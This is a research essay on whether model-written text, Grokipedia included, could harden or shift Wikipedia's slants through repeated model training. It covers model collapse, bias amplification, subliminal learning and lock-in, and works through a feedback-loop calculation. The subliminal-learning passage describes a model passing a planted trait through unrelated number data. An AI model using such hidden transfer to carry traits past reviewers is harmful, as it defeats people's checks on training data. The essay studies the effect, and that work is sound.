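A chatbot that looks up Grokipedia can repeat its errors, and during the freeze it could also have retrieved an article months out of date. Grokipedia could have a lasting effect on a model's dispositions only if the model were trained on its text, and there is no good public evidence that a major developer has included it in a pretraining corpus. DiResta raised the possibility as an open question in a Lawfare discussion, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* mentions it only as something that may happen. The crawl for Olmo 3 ended ten months before Grokipedia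 existed.

Newer web crawls could easily include Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* comes with a public download of almost the entire launch version, and other researchers have already fine-tuned Qwen3 models on its political articles. If Grokipedia's 6 million articles average just 1,000 words, they contain about 8 billion tokens, twice as many as a cleaned copy of English Wikipedia.

Deduplication would make Grokipedia's influence more political. A developer who removes near-identical pages will drop many of Grokipedia's copies of Wikipedia articles or keep them instead of the originals, which makes little difference because the text is nearly the same. The articles that Grok rewrote, which are disproportionately about politics, history and controversial subjects, would stay in the corpus alongside Wikipedia's versions.

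Some evidence suggests that Grokipedia already affects Wikipedia through its human editors. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia's launch, those with a Grokipedia counterpart received more page views and more human edits, and the increase in editing was larger where the two versions differed more. Wikipedia's editors no longer accept Grokipedia as a source, but they can read it, notice something missing from their own article and look for a better source.

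## Would the norms harden, drift or hold steady over training generations?

A slant in Wikipedia could grow stronger over training generations if models learn it, people use those models to write more of the encyclopedia, and later models learn from that text. In experiments on repeated training, models lose rare material if the original text isn't kept in the training data, but slants and stereotypes grow in some experiments and fade in others. A rough calculation suggests that this feedback is weak on most subjects, because Wikipedia's articles are a small part of the training data. If model-written text changes Wikipedia, it will probably do more to make the encyclopedia resemble the rest of that data than to exaggerate its existing slants.

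### Rare material goes first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained another model on that dataset, had it write a new one, and continued for nine generations.

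The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text. When the researchers kept none of the original text, the perplexity of later models was 20 to 28 points higher. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original for each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

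Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse, and it begins with whatever is rare. Suppose one article in 1,000 mentions a minority view of some historical event. A model learns this perfectly and writes 1,000 new articles, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the view. The chance that none of them does is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the view is missing from the next model's training data, and that model can't bring it back. Wikipedia's editors also leave out views that hardly any reliable source supports, but they are supposed to check the sources first. In this example, the view disappears by chance, however good its sources are.

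The experiment measured quality and diversity, not values. Its models also generated text with beam search, which sped up the loss because it looks for highly probable continuations and tends to skip unusual ones.

### Keeping the old text

Developers don't normally throw away their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two policies. In one, each generation's text replaced the text before it. In the other, they added it to everything they already had. They trained small models from scratch on short stories for children. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was model-written.)

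With replacement, the smallest model's perplexity rose from 6.2 in the first generation to 10.9 in the fourth and 18.4 in the tenth. With accumulation, it fell from 6.2 to 5.7 by the fourth generation. The larger amount of training text under accumulation explains only part of the difference. When the researchers enlarged the replacement datasets to the same size, perplexity still rose to 8.8 by the fourth generation.

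They also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after one. With accumulation, it is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.64. New text makes up a smaller and smaller share of the collection, so each generation's mistakes count for less.

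This is reassuring about random mistakes, which point in different directions and partly cancel. A slant doesn't cancel. Suppose every model adds the same small push in the same direction. Putting that into the equation of Gerstgrasser and colleagues gives a total push, after *n* generations of accumulation, of

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

times the push from one model. After 10 generations this is about 1.9, compared with 9 under replacement, and after 100 it is about 4.2. It has no upper limit, although it grows very slowly. So keeping the old text protects quality better than it protects balance, unless people also keep adding new text of their own.

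### Do slants grow?

For *Bias Amplification* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on political text it had generated itself. They report in a summary for the AI auditing company Holistic AI that the model leaned further right with each round. None of the three remedies they tried, including accumulation, stopped the slant from growing, even when model collapse was under control. Different groups of the model's artificial neurons seemed to be responsible for the slant and the collapse.

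This experiment does concern stance, and it fits the point about pushes that don't cancel out. It also gives a reason not to assume that repeated training would move today's left-leaning answers further left. But GPT-2 is tiny and old, and its training text was all about politics.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used text closer to Wikipedia's biographies. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short professional biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies, starting from the first 30 tokens of real ones, so roughly half of each text was its own. After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two occupations, such as nurse and physician. They scored how much its accuracy differed between men and women within each occupation. A model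 that recognises female nurses but mistakes male nurses for physicians gets a high score, so lower scores are better.

In one version of the experiment, each round continued training the previous round's model. In another, each round started from the same earlier model, and only the text carried over. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

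| Round | Gender gap, continued model | MMLU, continued model | Gender gap, fresh start | MMLU, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 17.5 | 42.2% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 17.4 | 40.3% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 14.2 | 39.9% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 17.9 | 39.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general quality clearly suffers. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while MMLU hardly moved. The evidence from later rounds is weaker. In the continued model, the next big jump came in round 4, when the model had already lost about half of its advantage over guessing. With a fresh start, nearly all of the increase came in round 1 and the gap then fluctuated, which looks like a single increase rather than a bias that compounds. Training on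 the human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, before any training on generated text.

The widest-ranging experiment found that traits grew little over successive generations of models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each starting model one of seven traits, including flattery of the user, superstitious optimism, a low opinion of humanity and a gloomy view of NVIDIA's shares. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing.) Each model then wrote the training text for the next one. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points from the fourth cycle onwards.

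The experiments closest to pretraining used free-form documents and started fresh each time. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. In the rest it stayed about the same or faded. The experiments on chat answers gave similar results, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but nearly vanished with 26. When they repeated that run ten times with different random seeds, it didn't grow in any of them. Models that did show strong amplification usually became incoherent too. One ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis, and Wikipedia volunteers would presumably notice text like that.

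Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues kept training the same model with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and always treated the latest model's answer as the better one. Traits grew over a wide range of settings, while the text often stayed coherent. The traits mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. A company could accidentally create a similar loop if it kept updating one chatbot on ratings from users who had come to like its habits.

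These results don't fully agree. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) offers one possible explanation, based on the theory of iterated learning. Psychologists developed this theory to study chains of people who each learn something, such as a made-up language, from the person before. Each learner changes it slightly towards what they already expect, and these changes build up along the chain. According to Roe and colleagues, the theoretical part of the paper proves that biases in a model's starting assumptions will grow in the same way.

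If this explanation is right, a model's own leanings should grow and traits that someone has planted in it should often fade. GPT-2's political slant and the Qwen model's stereotypes came from the models' earlier training, while Roe and colleagues planted the traits they studied. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation across the three experiments, which also differ in size, training method and subject. It would matter a good deal for the encyclopedia, because the leanings that grow would come from a model's whole training corpus, and only a small part of that is Wikipedia.

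### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A model may also pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

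If subliminal learning worked in general, an editor could check every sentence of a model-written article about beetles and still let the model's politics through to models trained on it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

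The effect also depended on context. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training. The test used the same opening instruction as the training, which told the model that it was Qwen. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect at all.

Pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters and uses text in millions of contexts, so this mechanism is unlikely to carry much from an encyclopedia into a new model. It is too early to rule out hidden transfer altogether, because Liu and colleagues found that smaller models picked up a larger one's political preferences from its answers to maths problems. They confirmed with full fine-tuning that models exaggerate a majority opinion, but they list no such check for the transfer experiment.

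### Lock-in between users and models

Values could also circulate between models and their users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that chatbots learn beliefs from their users, repeat them to other users and then learn them again, until a whole population is sure of something false.

In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate a quantity. Each person keeps making noisy observations and tells a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines the beliefs and tells everyone the result. People treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains what they said earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. The chatbot then learns the overconfident beliefs, and everyone counts them again.

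Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. The group is certain to lock in a false belief if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, new observations eventually correct any early mistake. Above it, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while real observations come in at a steady rate, so early mistakes persist. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ need to be only slightly over 0.1 to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that having millions of users wouldn't automatically be enough to cross it, since people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

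They also simulated 100 people with copies of a small OpenAI model. The copies had opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is a weak test of what people would do, because the copies got no new evidence and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

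The real-world data came from WildChat and covered 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, the trend turned downward after each of three switches to a newer version. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The measures also track mainly the subjects users raised, not their opinions on them, so someone who asked fewer questions about religion hadn't necessarily changed their mind about it.

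Wikipedia's sourcing rules partly protect against this kind of double counting, but they fail when editors can't tell where a source got its claim.

### A simple model of the loop

None of these experiments combines an encyclopedia, volunteers and a realistic training corpus. The following model does, but it is only an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. It tracks one slant, such as how favourably articles treat one side of a dispute. The slant is measured from a reference that the researcher chooses, which might be a careful survey of the scholarly literature. A slant of zero means that the text matches the reference.

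- *d* is the encyclopedia's deviation from the reference.
- *e* is the deviation of what human editors write.
- *o* is the deviation of all the other training data.
- *s* is the share of the encyclopedia that is model-written and survives editing.
- *w* is the encyclopedia's weight in training, for this subject.
- *g* is how much a model exaggerates the average slant of its training data. If *g* is 1, the model reproduces it exactly.

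A model's training data has an average deviation of *wd* + (1 − *w*)*o*, and the model multiplies this by *g*. Human editors write the remaining share of the encyclopedia. After one training generation, the deviation is therefore

next *d* = (1 − *s*)*e* + *sg*(*wd* + (1 − *w*)*o*)

The current *d* affects the next one only through the product *sgw*. This is the loop gain, the share of a deviation that returns to the encyclopedia after one training generation. If it is below 1, each echo is weaker than the one before, and *d* settles at

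*d* = ((1 − *s*)*e* + *sg*(1 − *w*)*o*) ÷ (1 − *sgw*)

If it is 1 or more, a steady push in one direction makes *d* grow without limit. In reality *d* would eventually stop growing, since an article can't be more than completely one-sided.

Suppose human editors have a deviation of 0.10, other training data has a deviation of 0.20, and models exaggerate by 30%, so *g* is 1.3. Wikipedia has a weight of 0.1, which is higher than is realistic for most subjects, and models write 15% of the text. Starting from 0.10, the calculation is as follows:

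1. The training data averages 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.19.
2. The model exaggerates this to 1.3 × 0.19 = 0.247.
3. The new encyclopedia is 85% human and 15% model-written, so its deviation is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.247 ≈ 0.1221.
4. The next generation trains on that encyclopedia, and the deviation becomes 0.1225. After this it barely changes.

The loop gain is 0.15 × 1.3 × 0.1 = 0.0195, so only about 2% of any deviation feeds back into the next generation. Nearly all of the increase, from 0.10 to 0.1221, happens in the first generation, before any model has trained on the changed articles. Feedback from those articles adds another 0.0004. The rest of the increase comes mainly from other training data and partly from the model's exaggeration.

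The table shows what happens with different inputs, keeping *e* at 0.10 and *g* at 1.3.

| Situation | *s* | *w* | *o* | Loop gain | *d* settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0195 | 0.122 |
| Models write 1% of the text | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0013 | 0.101 |
| Models write everything | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.269 |
| Other data is as slanted as the editors | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0195 | 0.105 |
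| Other data matches the reference | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.087 |
| Obscure subject, mostly learned from Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.110 |
| The same subject, with models writing everything | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.04 | grows without limit |

Model-written text can make the encyclopedia less slanted if the other training data is closer to the reference than the editors are. If models wrote everything and didn't exaggerate, *d* would end up equal to *o*, meaning the encyclopedia would eventually reflect the rest of the web, whatever its volunteers had once written.

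With a weight of 0.1, runaway growth is practically impossible, because models would have to exaggerate tenfold even if they wrote the whole encyclopedia. It is more plausible for obscure subjects, as the last row of the table shows. It might also be more plausible in a small language where Wikipedia makes up most of the text online, especially if a few editors publish many machine translations. But models also apply what they have learned in other languages, which should lower the edition's real weight.

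The value of *g* is the least certain input. Liu and colleagues found clear exaggeration in post-training, which would put *g* above 1, though it fell close to 1 when models reasoned before answering. Most of the runs by Roe and colleagues suggest a value of 1 or less. *g* could also differ between salience, stance and manner, and each would then need its own calculation.

### What the model leaves out

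The biggest omission is probably models' influence on editors. An editor may ask a chatbot to explain a dispute before writing about it by hand, and no detector will flag the result. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) makes a related argument that models could shift opinion across a platform by polishing people's posts before publication.

This is easy to add. Suppose everything human editors write moves a fifth of the way from their own position towards the model's. With 15% of the text model-written, the model's effective share is then

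0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32

and the deviation settles near 0.149, not 0.122. So a moderate influence on the people who write 85% of the encyclopedia does more than the 15% that models write themselves. A ban on model-written text wouldn't prevent it.

The model also replaces the whole encyclopedia in every generation, whereas most of Wikipedia's text is old and changes slowly. If only 5% of the text were replaced each generation, the deviation would settle at the same value but take about 14 generations to get halfway there. A 15% share is closer to the estimates for new articles and drafts than to anything researchers have found in existing articles, so the 1% row is more realistic for the next few years.

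Other training data isn't fixed either. Models write a growing part of the web, which creates a separate loop. If 30% of other training text came from models and they exaggerated by the same 30%, this loop's gain would be 0.39, compared with 0.0195 for the encyclopedia. The deviation in the other training text would rise from 0.20 to about 0.23, which would raise the encyclopedia's deviation slightly, to 0.128. Developers can weaken this loop by keeping older text or filtering out generated pages, or strengthen it by having models rewrite web text for training.

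Finally, equations like these treat a slant as a constant, but a volunteer community can notice it, argue about it and vote to change the rules. English Wikipedia's editors voted to ban most model-written text, which should reduce *s* if people obey. They could also change *e* by regrading a popular source or rewriting the policy on due weight, as they have done before.

### Entrenchment, drift or stability

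The main argument for entrenchment concerns salience, or how readily a subject comes up. A person without an article is less likely to appear in a model's answers, so fewer people will write about her, and she will still lack the independent coverage that Wikipedia's notability rule requires. Repeated training makes rare material rarer, and the experiment with biographies shows that existing associations can get stronger. Entrenchment doesn't require a high loop gain across the whole encyclopedia, and it would happen most easily on subjects with few other sources and few people checking.

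If the norms were hardening in this way, articles on disputes where the scholarship hasn't changed would cover fewer minority views each year, and different language editions would choose more similar subjects and examples. Another sign would be if editors downgraded a newspaper they used to trust, but new models went on recommending it for years and editors who consulted them kept restoring citations to it.

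The norms might drift because models bring in habits from elsewhere. In the worked example, other training data accounts for most of the change, and post-training adds other habits, such as bland praise. Grokipedia shows how far a company can change an encyclopedia on purpose, but it isn't evidence of how far one would drift by itself.

If the norms drifted, articles with a lot of model-written text would move away from comparable human-written ones and towards the models' habits in other writing. The direction would also depend on the model. If editors in one country mostly used Chinese models and editors in another mostly used American ones, their articles on the same dispute would grow apart in ways that the cited sources couldn't explain. Entrenchment would instead push both sets of articles further in the direction Wikipedia was already heading.

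Stability is the best-supported outcome for now, at least on English Wikipedia. Little of the existing text appears to be model-written, volunteers delete some of the model-written text that is added, and developers can keep using old copies. The copy used to train Olmo 3 dates from March 2023, too early to include much model-written text. Traits planted in models usually persisted or faded over repeated training, and a new model trained from scratch doesn't inherit its predecessor's parameters. But most of these protections depend on people's continued effort, so stability would be less likely if the volunteers left or developers stopped keeping older text.

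Two findings together would suggest that the norms were holding steady. Model-written text that survived editing would remain a small, stable share of Wikipedia, and models would give much the same answers whether they had trained on a 2022 copy of it or a much later one. The answers would have to match on obscure subjects as well as famous ones, because an average over all subjects could hide a few thousand articles that had changed completely. It would also help to know what the editors of those articles had been reading, since the share of model-written text could stay stable while more human writers got their ideas from chatbots.
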